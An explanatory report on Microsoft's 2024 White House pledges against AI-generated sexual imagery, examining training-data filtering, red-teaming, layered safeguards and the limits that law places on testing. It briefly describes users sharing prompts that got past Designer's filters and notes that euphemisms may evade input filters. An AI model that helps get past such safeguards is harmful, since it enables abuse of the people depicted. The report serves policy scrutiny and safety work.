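# Microsoft's 2024 White House pledges against AI-generated image-based sexual abuse

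## What Microsoft promised in September 2024

Image-based sexual abuse is the making, sharing or threatened sharing of sexual images of a person without that person's consent. It is older than generative AI, but image generators (AI models that turn a written description into a picture) made it possible without a real intimate photograph. On 12 September 2024 the Biden White House announced that several AI companies, including Microsoft, had volunteered to curb the problem in the models themselves. Microsoft promised to source its training data (the images and captions a model learns from) responsibly, to test its models for abusive output, and to remove nude images from the training data "when appropriate". These were voluntary public commitments to the government, and no law directly enforces them.

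### NCII and CSAM

The White House applied the term "image-based sexual abuse" to two kinds of material, real or AI-generated: non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which shows an adult who did not agree to the image being made or shared, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which shows a minor. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), a report for the child-protection non-profit Thorn, defines CSAM as an image or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. A lewd picture of a child counts even if the child is not engaged in sexual activity.

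US law has long banned making or possessing sexual images of children (CSAM), even fake ones, PBS reported in May 2024. That month, federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man who they said had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make such images. Whether a sexual image of an adult is abusive, by contrast, depends on consent, which can't be determined from the image alone. In September 2024, no federal criminal law covered the sharing of nonconsensual intimate images (NCII) of adults. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made publishing such images a crime, including those made with AI, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It did not change the rules for how companies train and test their models.

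Companies also handle CSAM and NCII differently. They can compare files against lists of known CSAM and report matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house, without waiting for a victim to complain. With NCII, a company usually depends on the person in the picture to come forward. Companies also cannot freely experiment with CSAM. Meta told Portnoff and Simpson that federal law forbids creating it even to test a safety system.

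### From the Call to Action to the pledges

The announcement grew out of a White House appeal of 23 May 2024, *A Call to Action to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (Klein and Prabhakar, 2024). Jennifer Klein, director of the White House Gender Policy Council, and Arati Prabhakar, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked industry for four kinds of voluntary commitment. They wanted payment companies to cut off sites that depend on this abuse for income, and cloud providers and app stores to curb services marketed for making sexual images without consent. They also wanted phone software developers to protect stored pictures better, and platforms to join services that help survivors get images removed. They also called on Congress to strengthen the law.

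That list did not include training data or model testing, although Klein and Prabhakar invited further ideas. The September announcement, which the White House timed to the thirtieth anniversary of the Violence Against Women Act, centred on both topics. Microsoft had a particular reason to take part, because fake sexual images of Taylor Swift had spread on X that January and, according to the US news outlet The 19th, came from Microsoft's own image generator.

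The White House set out the commitments as follows:

1. **Sourcing.** The companies commit to "responsibly sourcing their datasets and safeguarding them from image-based sexual abuse."
2. **Testing.** They commit to "incorporating feedback loops and iterative stress-testing strategies in their development processes", the purpose being "to guard against AI models outputting image-based sexual abuse."
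3. **Nude images.** They commit to "removing nude images from AI training datasets", but only "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model."

Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI made all three promises. Common Crawl, which maintains a huge archive of the open web that AI developers train on, made only the one on sourcing.

Most of this wording dates from April 2024, when Microsoft joined Safety by Design, a set of child-safety commitments for generative AI drawn up by Thorn and another non-profit, All Tech Is Human. The promises on sourcing and testing repeat two of its headings almost word for word, with "image-based sexual abuse" in place of CSAM and related material. This change improved the promises by extending them to adults. However, the White House left out details from the April text, in which Microsoft promised to detect and remove CSAM from its training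 data, report confirmed cases to the authorities, run "structured, scalable and consistent" stress tests throughout development, and share its progress regularly.

Only the promise on nude images is new. The closest precedent is a passage in the April commitments about models trained on both adult sexual content and innocent pictures of children, which combine the two to generate abuse material that was never in the training data.

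### What Microsoft was already doing

In the same announcement, the White House also listed actions that companies had taken since May or were continuing. According to the list, Microsoft was working with StopNCII.org, a free service that lets adults fingerprint their intimate images without uploading them, on a pilot to find and delist copies in Bing's image results. It was also developing public service announcements to point victims to reliable help and "continuing to demote low quality content" in search. GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns, was listed separately for changing its policies to ban the sharing of software designed for, or promoting, the creation of synthetic NCII.

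These entries describe work in progress rather than commitments like the three above, so Microsoft could have ended the Bing pilot a month later without breaking its word. Elsewhere in that list, Cash App, Square and Snap do "commit" to things. According to its letter to Senator Jeanne Shaheen, Microsoft had already announced the pilot on 5 September, a week before the White House event.

In May, Klein and Prabhakar had asked cloud providers to curb services marketed for creating these images. Microsoft, which runs one of the largest clouds in the world, did not commit to this in the September text.

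Microsoft also signed a separate set of voluntary principles against image-based sexual abuse that day, which is easy to confuse with the pledges. ABC News' *Tech companies commit to fighting harmful AI sexual imagery* lists Microsoft, Bumble, Discord, Match Group, Meta and TikTok among the backers. The Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort jointly with two other advocacy groups, the National Network to End Domestic Violence and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative.

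### How much the words bind

The White House set no deadline or measure of success for the three promises, named no auditor and required no reporting. It also did not define "responsibly". The phrase "their datasets" leaves unclear whether the promise covers models that another company trained and Microsoft built into a product, and whether it covers models already in use.

The qualifier on nude images is even looser, because each company decides what is appropriate and need not tell anyone what it decided. A signatory could remove nothing and say that removal was never appropriate. There are still decent reasons for a qualifier, since a classifier that blocks nudity has to learn from nude images, and a medical model may need them too. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told The 19th that she wanted to see how the five companies would manage the removal, since it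 is hard to remove abusive images while keeping those of scientific or artistic value.

The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, and a plainly false public promise might count as deception. But wording this loose would give the agency little basis for a case.

The White House acknowledged this. Hinchliffe and Ajemian (2024) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft join White House commitment to prevent AI deepfakes* that the companies were responsible for holding themselves to the pledges. Klein saw the pledges' value in recognizing the problem: "It names it and acknowledges it's real harm." She had said in May that Congress still needed to act, even with voluntary commitments. A senior official told The 19th that the agreements were a first step, and that some of the companies had never before said publicly what they were doing about the problem.

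Critics focused on the lack of enforcement. Nonnecke said that voluntary commitments can let companies set the standards by which others judge them, but she also called them one of the most efficient tools available while Congress was deadlocked. Nicole Gill of the campaign group Accountable Tech took the pledges with "a serious grain of salt", because nobody could enforce them and few people had the resources to follow up. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer for victims of online abuse, said that big technology companies had been making such pledges for a decade while the abuse spread on their platforms.

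Another complaint was that even full compliance by the five companies would leave other tools for making sexual deepfakes in circulation. The 19th noted that people who make these images often prefer specialised "nudify" apps, and that open models trained on bad data had already spread too widely to recall.

### What would count as keeping or breaking each promise

Good evidence on **sourcing** would be an account of where Microsoft's image data comes from, what share of it Microsoft has scanned for known abuse images, and how many it found and reported. Other companies have shown that such figures can be published. Metaphysic, a small film-effects developer, told Portnoff and Simpson that it had audited all its datasets and found no CSAM. Google said that in 2025 it had found CSAM while preparing training data and had reported it to NCMEC. Evidence of a breach would be known abuse images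 in data that Microsoft used after September 2024. Outsiders can look for these in open datasets, but finding them in a private one would probably take a leak or a lawsuit, so a lack of reports from researchers is only weak evidence that Microsoft has complied.

The promise on **testing** concerns a process, so one abusive image from a Microsoft product does not break it. Microsoft would break it by releasing a model without such testing or by leaving open a weakness it knew about. Repeated failures on simple prompts would be strong circumstantial evidence of a breach. To show that it had kept the promise, Microsoft would need to publish how many of its models it tested, on how many prompts, how often they failed and what it changed as a result. Google gave Thorn some of this information, reporting more than 19,000 adversarial child-safety prompts and over 700,000 model responses evaluated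 in 2024, but no failure rate.

For **nude images**, it would be enough for Microsoft to list each of its image models, say whether it removed nudity from the training data, and explain why if it did not. Mistral AI, a French developer, told Thorn that its classifiers remove all nudity from image data before training, which shows that a developer can state this plainly. It is hard to imagine what would prove a breach. The clearest case would be a general-purpose image generator that Microsoft trained on nude images and could give no reason for keeping them.

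### Who checks

Nobody is responsible for checking the pledges as a whole. The closest equivalent is the reporting under Safety by Design, which the White House pointed to in its announcement. That programme is about children, so the half of the pledges that concerns adults has no reporting channel.

Members of the programme agree to report regularly on their progress. Thorn (2025) published updates in July 2024, October 2024 and January 2025, but these covered only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic, three small companies. The first report to include Microsoft was Portnoff and Simpson's annual report of October 2025, which covered the year to April 2025. Thorn let the eleven member companies either answer a survey on what they had done, with figures, or supply a link to a document they had already published. Anthropic and Google did both, while Microsoft supplied a link to its own paper on AI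 and child sexual exploitation risks.

As a result, the body of the report, which covers nine sub-principles company by company, has no entry for Microsoft. It mentions Microsoft once, because Civitai wanted a licence for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's image-matching technology. Companies that answered the survey could also let Thorn list what they had promised and not yet done. Four companies have such lists: Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI. None of them signed the White House pledges, so there is no gap analysis for the five companies that made all three promises.

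Portnoff and Simpson state that Thorn has not independently confirmed or investigated the survey answers or the linked documents. Thorn's summary of the year, *Safety by Design* (2025), argues that third-party assessment finds blind spots that internal teams miss. Thorn hopes that technical standards will eventually make outside audits possible.

No published study appears to have scored companies on the 2024 pledges. The closest one covers eight broader commitments on AI safety, security and trust that Microsoft and others made to the White House in July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Microsoft scored 22 out of 30 (73.3%), placing fourth behind OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic (80.0%) and Google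 (76.7%), and well above the average of 53.3%.

That is a respectable result for disclosure, but it is weak evidence about image abuse because only one indicator concerned protecting children, and the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even where a company's other conduct contradicted it. Microsoft missed the indicator on whether red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) covered every risk named in the commitments; only OpenAI and Anthropic met it. Microsoft also missed the indicator on giving trust and safety teams real authority.

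Wang and colleagues comment fairly favorably on the 2024 pledges. They had recommended that governments tailor commitments to each company's role, and they credit the White House with doing so for Meta and Microsoft. But the tailoring is in the list of work already under way. Meta signed none of the three commitments, and Microsoft's are identical to Adobe's. The three commitments also fall well short of the researchers' other recommendations, precise wording and public verification.

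### After January 2025

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and dissolved the Gender Policy Council, one of the two White House offices behind the Call to Action. The other, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, remained. The pledges did not depend on the order or the Council. Wang and colleagues note that the 2023 commitments survived the end of the order, and the same logic holds for the 2024 pledges, because the companies had made them and a new president could not repeal them. The announcement is now archived under a banner labeling it "historical material".

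The signatories could still have dropped their commitments without announcing it. In March 2025 People of Color in Tech (2025) reported that Anthropic had removed its 2023 commitments from its website but left up those on image-based sexual abuse; a co-founder said the company still meant to honour the ones it had removed. Microsoft does not appear to have withdrawn any of its commitments. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* (2026) announced that the company had extended its use of StopNCII.org fingerprints from Bing to other consumer services, though it had never formally promised to continue that work.

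## Training data: responsible sourcing and the removal of nude images

Microsoft's promises on sourcing and on nude images both concern the pictures used to train a model. If those pictures include CSAM, the model can learn to produce more of it. Removing the CSAM doesn't fully prevent this, because a model can also produce it by combining adult sexual content with innocent pictures of children, as the April 2024 commitments recognised. Portnoff and Simpson call this "compositional generalization" and want more companies to work on it.

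Something similar applies to adults. Since its *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (June 2026), Microsoft has described its image models as accepting photographs to edit as well as text. If such a model has also learned from nude images what a naked body looks like, it has most of what it needs to fake a nude of the person in the photograph. Removing nude images from the training data would probably reduce that ability, at least in part, while removing every abusive image would not. The promise to remove nude images, the vaguest of the three, could therefore also be the most useful.

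A developer can also try to keep sexual content separate from pictures of children. Metaphysic, the film-effects company, told Portnoff and Simpson that it does this so that its models never train on the combination. It said that its sexual-content detector was around 95% accurate and that its tools for estimating age were generally less accurate.

### What each check misses

Developers can screen training images by matching them against known CSAM, by looking for nudity, or by checking consent and licences.

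Hash matching, which compares images by their digital fingerprints, rarely flags an innocent picture, but it only detects images that somebody has already found and listed, so it misses new abuse images, including AI-generated ones.

A nudity classifier analyzes the image itself, so it can catch images that are not on any list of known images, but it cannot determine whether the person pictured consented. It also misses some child sexual abuse material (CSAM) because, as Portnoff and Simpson point out, exploitative pictures of children may show no nudity. They add that CSAM has features that other nude images may lack, such as low production value and attempts to hide where it was made. They conclude that general adult-content filters are no substitute for tools built to find CSAM and backed by expert review.

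Consent and licence checks rely on paperwork, which images crawled from the web usually lack. A licence normally comes from the copyright owner, often the photographer, and gives little information about the person photographed. Metaphysic requires consent from the people shown, but it gets all its data from film studios under contract, and its moderators look at every item. Doing the same for a billion pictures from the open web would be very hard.

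A nudity filter removes nude images whether or not the people in them consented to publication, so it can catch images that other checks miss. For example, a woman's former partner might take a nude photograph of her and later post it without her consent, and it would look like any other lawful nude online. Matching against CSAM lists would not catch it because she is an adult. A licence check might not catch it either, since the former partner probably owns the copyright and could license the picture to a developer. A sourcing check would stop it only if it required proof of the woman's own consent.

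But the qualifier in the pledge would let Microsoft keep the photograph. Keeping it would be hard to reconcile with the separate promise to safeguard datasets from image-based sexual abuse, though Microsoft would have no way of knowing that the image was abusive.

Even a good filter misses many nude images in a very large training set. Suppose, as an illustration, that 1% of a billion training images are nude. A filter that catches 99% of them removes 9.9 million and leaves 100,000. One that catches 95% leaves 500,000. Filters also remove some images that aren't nude. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of the other 990 million, the developer would lose another 9.9 million images, many of them presumably of people on beaches or in sportswear. Developers therefore have a commercial reason not to set their filters too strictly.

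### The argument over "when appropriate"

The case for the qualifier rests on medicine, art and nudity classifiers, which need nude images to learn from. The need for such training data is a more serious problem for CSAM detectors. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects CSAM in images, with separate sections on the composition and handling of the classifier's training data.

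Filtering can also distort the remaining data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (June 2022) describes how the company reduced the explicit material in its image generator's training data and then had to correct a bias that the filters had introduced.

Most of these reasons, however, apply to other kinds of model. A company can train a nudity detector on nude images and still keep them out of its image generator, and "depending on the purpose of the model" ought to mean just that. The medical argument doesn't apply to Microsoft's generators either. The *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) describes the data as general-purpose rather than restricted to a field like healthcare.

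Art is the harder case, because people may reasonably ask a general image generator for something in the style of a classical nude. Keeping nude images may also have a technical benefit, if training on unclothed bodies helps a model draw clothed ones. But Microsoft states in the same model card that it aims to reduce sexual images even when a user asks for them. If the company intends to block most of the output anyway, it loses less by removing nude images from the training data.

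The qualifier matters most for images of adults. Companies can find known CSAM without a nudity filter, but that filter is often the only automated check that catches pictures of adults posted without consent. Microsoft has not named any model that it exempts, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has used the qualifier.

### Before Microsoft had its own image model

When Microsoft signed the pledge in September 2024, its image products ran on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had chosen and filtered the training data. OpenAI made the same promises and told Portnoff and Simpson in general terms that it takes steps to remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and other harmful content from training data.

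Microsoft's pledge about its own datasets therefore had little immediate effect on the pictures its customers could make. It could apply to models that take in images but answer in text, such as Phi-3.5 Vision, and to images Microsoft was gathering for later use. Microsoft says the web crawl behind its later image generators began in February 2024, so it may have collected some of their training images before making the pledge.

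On a more generous reading, Microsoft had also promised to ask its supplier how it had cleaned its data. *Addressing AI and child sexual exploitation and abuse risks*, the paper Microsoft gave Thorn in place of survey answers, has a passage on working with OpenAI that describes sharing lessons and improving safety mechanisms but does not mention OpenAI's training data.

Microsoft's promises on data began to apply directly to a product in 2025, with MAI-Image-1, the first image generator that the company built itself.

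### What Microsoft discloses about MAI-Image

Microsoft released MAI-Image-2 in March 2026, version 2.5 in June and version 2.6 in August. It released MAI Image 2.7 on 17 November, according to its *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). For each model from 2 to 2.6, Microsoft has published a model card, which describes the model and its risks, and a data summary that follows a European Union template. Version 2.5-Pro shares a data summary with 2.5, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.5-Pro Model Card* (2026).

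Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.5* (2026) and *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026) repeat most of its *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2* (2026) word for word, with new names and dates.

Microsoft put the training data for all three models in the template's top size bracket, "more than 1 billion images". The bracket has no upper limit, so the real number could be much higher.

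The training images come from public datasets, commercial licences, other private suppliers, synthetic data and a web crawl. Microsoft names Wikipedia among the public sources but keeps its private suppliers confidential. It says it vets acquired data for use rights and compliance with privacy law. This vetting is the closest thing to a consent check in the summaries.

Bingbot, the crawler behind Microsoft's search engine, collected images from February 2024 to January 2026 for MAI-Image-2, and to May 2026 for the two later models. Microsoft says it leaves out paywalled pages, sites that have opted out of AI training, sites on a US government list of piracy markets, and content that breaks its responsible-AI policies. Only whoever runs a website can opt it out, so people whose pictures were posted there by someone else can't use this option.

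Microsoft answers "no" to both questions about training on users' data, one about the model and the other about Microsoft's other products. This helps protect private pictures, but Microsoft does not apply the same safeguard everywhere. In its *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which covers a text model, Microsoft reports using conversation logs from Copilot users who had not opted out.

The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* reports that Microsoft also advertised its MAI models as using "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data". According to the article, Microsoft drew partly on Common Crawl, the web archive whose maintainer signed the sourcing pledge. That evidence appears to concern the text model, but the image models also use crawled pictures, so licences can cover only part of their data.

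Microsoft is much less clear about what its filtering removes. It calls its datasets "safety-filtered" and says that its classifiers remove "sensitive" data, without defining either term. It also mentions "Bing safety filters" without explaining what they block. Microsoft does not mention nudity, NCII or CSAM in any of the three summaries, and it gives no figure for how many images it removed or how accurate its filters are.

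Microsoft writes that its web crawl leans towards "a handful of large social platforms and hosts", where people post pictures of each other, and refers readers to Section 3.2 for its filtering methods. Section 3.2 consists of one sentence: "Microsoft follows applicable laws and best practices to avoid or remove illegal content." Microsoft uses the same sentence for its text model. Elsewhere in the summaries, it says it paid special attention to images of people, including full-body shots.

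Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) lists "sexual content or nudity" among the things that image models may produce, and names data filtering as one of the company's defences. The filters probably remove at least some sexual images, but Microsoft does not say so, and the card does not show that the company removed nude images as a class.

### How an outside lab graded the summaries

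The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries. *Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out 242 questions for grading them. The transparency score covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness score covers accessibility and comprehension. An evaluator scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, then multiplies that score by a weight from 1 to 25 based on the information's importance.

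*MAI-Image-2* (2026), a July evaluation by AI Accountability Lab, gave Microsoft's summary 70.12% for transparency, a C+ ("adequate"), and 46.2% for usefulness, a D+ ("inadequate"). The summary's part on data processing, which includes the removal of illegal content, scored only 16.67% for completeness.

That number is 3 points out of 18, according to the lab's published weights. Microsoft earned the 3 for answering whether it had signed the EU's code of practice for these models. It earned none of the other 15, which were for describing any measures to avoid or remove illegal content. The lab therefore did not count the single sentence in Section 3.2 as a description of such measures. The same part of the summary still scored 75% for transparency overall, because most of the remaining points there concern copyright. A C+ is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft has been open about abusive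 images.

The lab also graded the summary without examining the data itself. Blankvoort and colleagues assume that a company's statements are correct unless the summary contradicts itself, so a summary can get a perfect score for correctness without anyone having checked its statements.

Microsoft's grades are ordinary for the industry. AI Accountability Lab's running table, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists the same grades for MAI-Image-2.5 as for its predecessor, and a C+ and a C for MAI-Image-2.6. OpenAI's GPT Images 2.0 matches MAI-Image-2, Meta's Muse Image does slightly worse on transparency, and Midjourney has a D and a D+. Adobe, which signed the same pledges as Microsoft, earned a B+ for usefulness with Firefly. The lab could not find summaries for several Google image models, including Imagen 4 Fast. In early December 2026, its lists did not yet include MAI Image 2.7.

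AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticises Microsoft for writing that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. It also notes that xAI's summary for Grok does not mention removing CSAM. Microsoft's summaries for MAI-Image do not mention it either.

### Microsoft beside Google, Meta and Mistral

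Other companies told Thorn more about their training data, though none gave a full account. The table compares their answers with Microsoft's 2026 documents. The answers cover the year to April 2025, except Google's, which cover a somewhat later period.

| Company | Method described | Mentions removing CSAM from training data | Mentions removing nudity from training data | Figure or finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
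| Google | Hash matching and child-safety classifiers, at several stages | Yes | No | Found "a number of instances" of CSAM in 2025 |
| Meta | Filtering of data sources, with two exceptions | Yes | No | None |
| Mistral AI | Nudity classifiers; exclusion of certain websites | Yes | Yes, all of it | 100% of datasets filtered |
| Microsoft | "Safety classifiers" and "Bing safety filters" | No | No | None |

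Each of these answers has weaknesses. Meta exempts datasets that people have fully reviewed and data from platforms that appear to screen for CSAM themselves. It judges whether they do partly from their terms of service and public statements. Mistral would not disclose how well its classifiers work, and Portnoff and Simpson note that Mistral's 100% figure refers to filtering for adult content, which may miss CSAM. Mistral also had no image generator of its own, so removing all nudity was a smaller sacrifice for it than it might be for Microsoft.

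Google's approach may be the closest to Microsoft's. Google told Portnoff and Simpson that many of its datasets come from sources with child protections already in place, such as Google Search, which removed more than a million web addresses for CSAM in 2024. Microsoft may get a similar benefit from Bing's filters. Unlike Microsoft, Google also described checking the datasets themselves.

None of the three mentioned NCII in its answers on training data. Anthropic did, and said it was adopting measures to keep out both NCII and CSAM and had begun to run a general adult-content filter over crawled images. It has less at stake because its models did not produce images in the period covered.

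Microsoft may have a fuller account that it has not published. According to Portnoff and Simpson, Thorn helped secure a requirement in the EU's code of practice that companies document how they remove CSAM from training data. Microsoft says in its data summaries that it has signed the code.

Microsoft does not appear to have reported finding any CSAM in its training data. That is not reassuring in itself, because Google found some, and a careful search of more than a billion images, many of them from social platforms, would probably find some too. Bing's filters may have caught it earlier, Microsoft may have reported it to the authorities without telling the public, or it may never have run the right check. Microsoft has the means to check, since it developed PhotoDNA and says it uses it on pictures that people upload to Bing Image Creator and Copilot. It has not said whether it also uses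 PhotoDNA on the images that train its models.

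## Stopping Microsoft's AI tools from producing abusive images

Filters leave some nude images in the training data, and a model can combine harmless material into something abusive, so Microsoft also has to test its models and guard the products that use them. Microsoft pledged to use "feedback loops" and "iterative stress-testing", but the White House text defines neither. Stress-testing here means red-teaming, and it is iterative if the developer fixes what the attackers found and then has them attack again. A feedback loop informs the people who build the filters about failures after release, such as those revealed by a user's complaint or a newly discovered trick.

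*How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a paper from the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child exploitation, recommends using misuse seen after launch to shape the next round of tests. Microsoft says it does this by reusing data from past incidents to test its classifiers, and by updating the filter or the model when someone finds a new way around a filter.

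### One request, layer by layer

Microsoft has described its safeguards mainly in connection with child abuse. Most of them should also apply when a user uploads a photograph of a clothed colleague and asks Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, for a nude version.

Microsoft first scans the uploaded photograph for known CSAM with PhotoDNA. If a picture in Bing's image tools matches, Microsoft keeps it out of its systems and reports the available information to law enforcement, according to its *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for the first half of 2026. An ordinary photograph of a colleague passes this check because it doesn't match any known CSAM.

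An input filter then checks the user's prompt. If it detects a request for an abusive image, Microsoft blocks the prompt before the model generates anything, and the user gets a warning or a refusal. The filter should catch an explicit request for a nude image but may miss a euphemism.

The next two layers affect the text that the model receives. In "prompt transformation", a language model rewrites the request, which can remove harmful wording, before passing it to the image model. Microsoft also gives the model standing instructions, known as metaprompts or system messages, to refuse sexual content involving minors. Microsoft does not say whether these instructions include a similar rule about real adults.

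If the model produces the picture anyway, an output classifier checks it for sexual or abusive content and is supposed to withhold it if it finds any. This layer is especially useful because it checks the picture itself, however innocently the user worded the request. It probably works less well on pictures that sexualise someone without showing nudity.

Microsoft also monitors for users who repeatedly try to make abusive images. It can suspend their accounts, and it must report attempts to make child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. No equivalent body acts for an adult victim, such as a colleague of the user. Copilot has a button for reporting bad output to trained moderators, but the user who asked for the picture is unlikely to press it, and the colleague can't because she doesn't see the output.

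Several imperfect layers can together provide a strong defence if they fail on different requests. For example, if the input filter missed 5% of forbidden requests and the output classifier independently missed 5% of the resulting pictures, only 0.25% would get through. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because people who find a request that gets past both layers will repeat and share it.

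### Why the law limits testing for CSAM

Red teams normally test a safeguard by trying to produce the content it should block, but US law bans this for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Position*, a 2026 paper by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, explains that AI developers have no exemption. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) may hold CSAM but may not generate it to test a model. Law enforcement may generate it for testing but often lacks the budget or expertise.

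A nude picture of an adult, by contrast, is not illegal in itself. A US red team can ask a model to make a nude image from a photograph of a consenting volunteer, or of a person who does not exist, and then delete the result. The Take It Down Act punishes publication, which a test doesn't require. So the law may explain why Microsoft publishes little about testing for CSAM, but not the lack of figures on tests involving images of adults.

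Some developers test for CSAM indirectly, with harmless stand-ins. Kale and colleagues trained image models on pictures of blonde people and, separately, on pictures of people in glasses. The models could then draw blonde people in glasses, though the training data contained no such pictures. The paper also cites a study by Cretu and colleagues that used glasses as a stand-in for nudity. After the researchers removed 94% of the pictures of children from the training data, the models could still draw a child wearing glasses. This is good evidence that partial filtering of training data is not enough. But such a test measures which concepts a model can combine, so a company can learn little from it about whether its filters would stop a real request for CSAM.

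Microsoft says only that legal constraints prevent "some" red-teaming for child exploitation and that it is discussing the problem with policymakers. Other developers avoid this testing entirely, according to Kale and colleagues.

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour law to protect companies that test their models for this purpose. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports her argument that red teams now work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders do not. The Justice Department could also publicly promise not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw it.

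One objection to a safe harbour is that offenders might pose as testers. Pfefferkorn would therefore protect only a company's employees and contractors. She has also met resistance from people in Congress who think a safe harbour would help big technology companies that deserve punishment. That seems a poor reason to leave a model untested, since children would suffer the consequences.

Arkansas already exempts such testing from its own law, and OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* recommends that other states adopt a "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor". But state exemptions are of limited use because federal law still applies.

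Britain, where the law had also obstructed tests for adult imagery, has gone further. In November 2025, Home Office minister David Hanson wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were blocked from testing whether a model could produce CSAM, NCII or extreme pornography, or faced significant legal risk if they tried. The government therefore widened a planned exemption for CSAM testing to cover all three. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that technology companies and child-safety charities could become authorised testers and check models before release.

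The Crime and Policing Act became law in April 2026, but it does not itself authorise any testers. The UK government's May 2026 factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes the testing defence as a power for a minister to permit relevant organisations to carry out the testing. A British permit would also not protect Microsoft's staff in the United States from American law.

### What Microsoft reports about its tests

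The best evidence that Microsoft is keeping its promise of iterative stress-testing is in the March 2026 model card for MAI-Image-2. Microsoft says its AI Red Team attacked the model in several rounds across eight categories of harm, using methods from plain requests to advanced attacks. The team reported the weaknesses it found to the developers, who worked on fixes, and then tested the model again.

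Microsoft reports the results much more vaguely. It says the number of findings "decreased significantly" and that the remaining ones generally took moderate to high effort to reproduce. It does not say how many findings there were at the start or the end, how many prompts the team tried, or what the eight categories were. A fall from 1,000 findings to 300 would fit that description, as would a fall from 20 to 2. In the same card, Microsoft scores the model's image quality at 1190, plus or minus 8, against 1093 for its predecessor.

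The card for MAI-Image-2.6, dated September 2026, has even less detail. Microsoft says it evaluated the model in "a range of adversarial safety scenarios" and found its safety "broadly consistent with the prior model version", but does not mention repeated rounds of testing or fixes. Microsoft also says it rebuilt the model "from the ground up" for editing pictures, the ability someone needs to sexualise a photograph of a real person. It does not say whether it tested for that misuse.

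The Tech Coalition argues against demanding a simple failure count, because 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts mean something different from 500 in 10 million, and a team may find more failures because it has become better at looking. It also worries that companies will test less if outsiders punish them for high numbers. The argument serves the industry's interests, but it is largely right about raw counts. The coalition proposes that companies disclose more, including what they tested, how they tested it, and what they changed afterwards. Microsoft's statement that findings fell significantly leaves out most of that context.

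### What the account restrictions show

The EU's Digital Services Act requires Microsoft to publish figures twice a year on Bing, including its image generator, Image Creator. The 2024 figures below come from Microsoft (2024) and Microsoft (2025), the 2025 figures from Microsoft's *Bing Transparency Report*, and the 2026 figures from the report on uploads mentioned above. The table leaves out the second half of 2025.

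| Period | Times Microsoft restricted access | Appeals | Products named |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 26,318 | 13,284 | Image Creator, including in Designer and Copilot |
| July–December 2024 | 13,687 | 6,591 | Image Creator, including in Copilot |
| January–June 2025 | 8,253 | 3,711 | Image Creator, including in Copilot Search |
| January–June 2026 | Not given | 1,817 | Image Creator and Video Creator |

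Restrictions fell by 69% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, but this does not show that abuse fell by as much. Microsoft launched Copilot as a separate service in October 2024, and the products it names change from one report to the next, so part of the fall may come from counting fewer products. Users may also have given up trying to make abusive images, or Microsoft may have caught fewer of those who tried.

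Microsoft says all the restrictions in the table were for attempts to bypass Image Creator's safety systems, but it does not say how many involved sexual images or how many of those showed real people. The total could also include people who tried to make gory pictures. The number of appeals is also a poor measure of wrongful suspensions, because Microsoft counts appeals worldwide, includes repeat appeals by the same person and does not say how many succeeded.

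The most important figure for the pledge is how many abusive pictures got through. Microsoft probably has an estimate of something close to it. The company says in its 2026 report, as in earlier ones, that Bing tracks its filters' error rates, including "under blocking" (letting through what they should have stopped), but it does not publish those rates.

In July 2024, Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered Microsoft and several other companies to report every six months for two years on how they tackle child sexual abuse, including AI-generated material. The order doesn't cover abuse of adults.

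### The failures of early 2024

The fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024 show why the pledge was needed. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that members of a Telegram group used Microsoft's Designer tool to make such images and shared prompts that got past its filters. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the explicit images and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters, so Designer is the likely but unproven source. Microsoft quickly strengthened the filters anyway. This was a kind of feedback loop, but it began only after a scandal involving one of the most famous women in the world.

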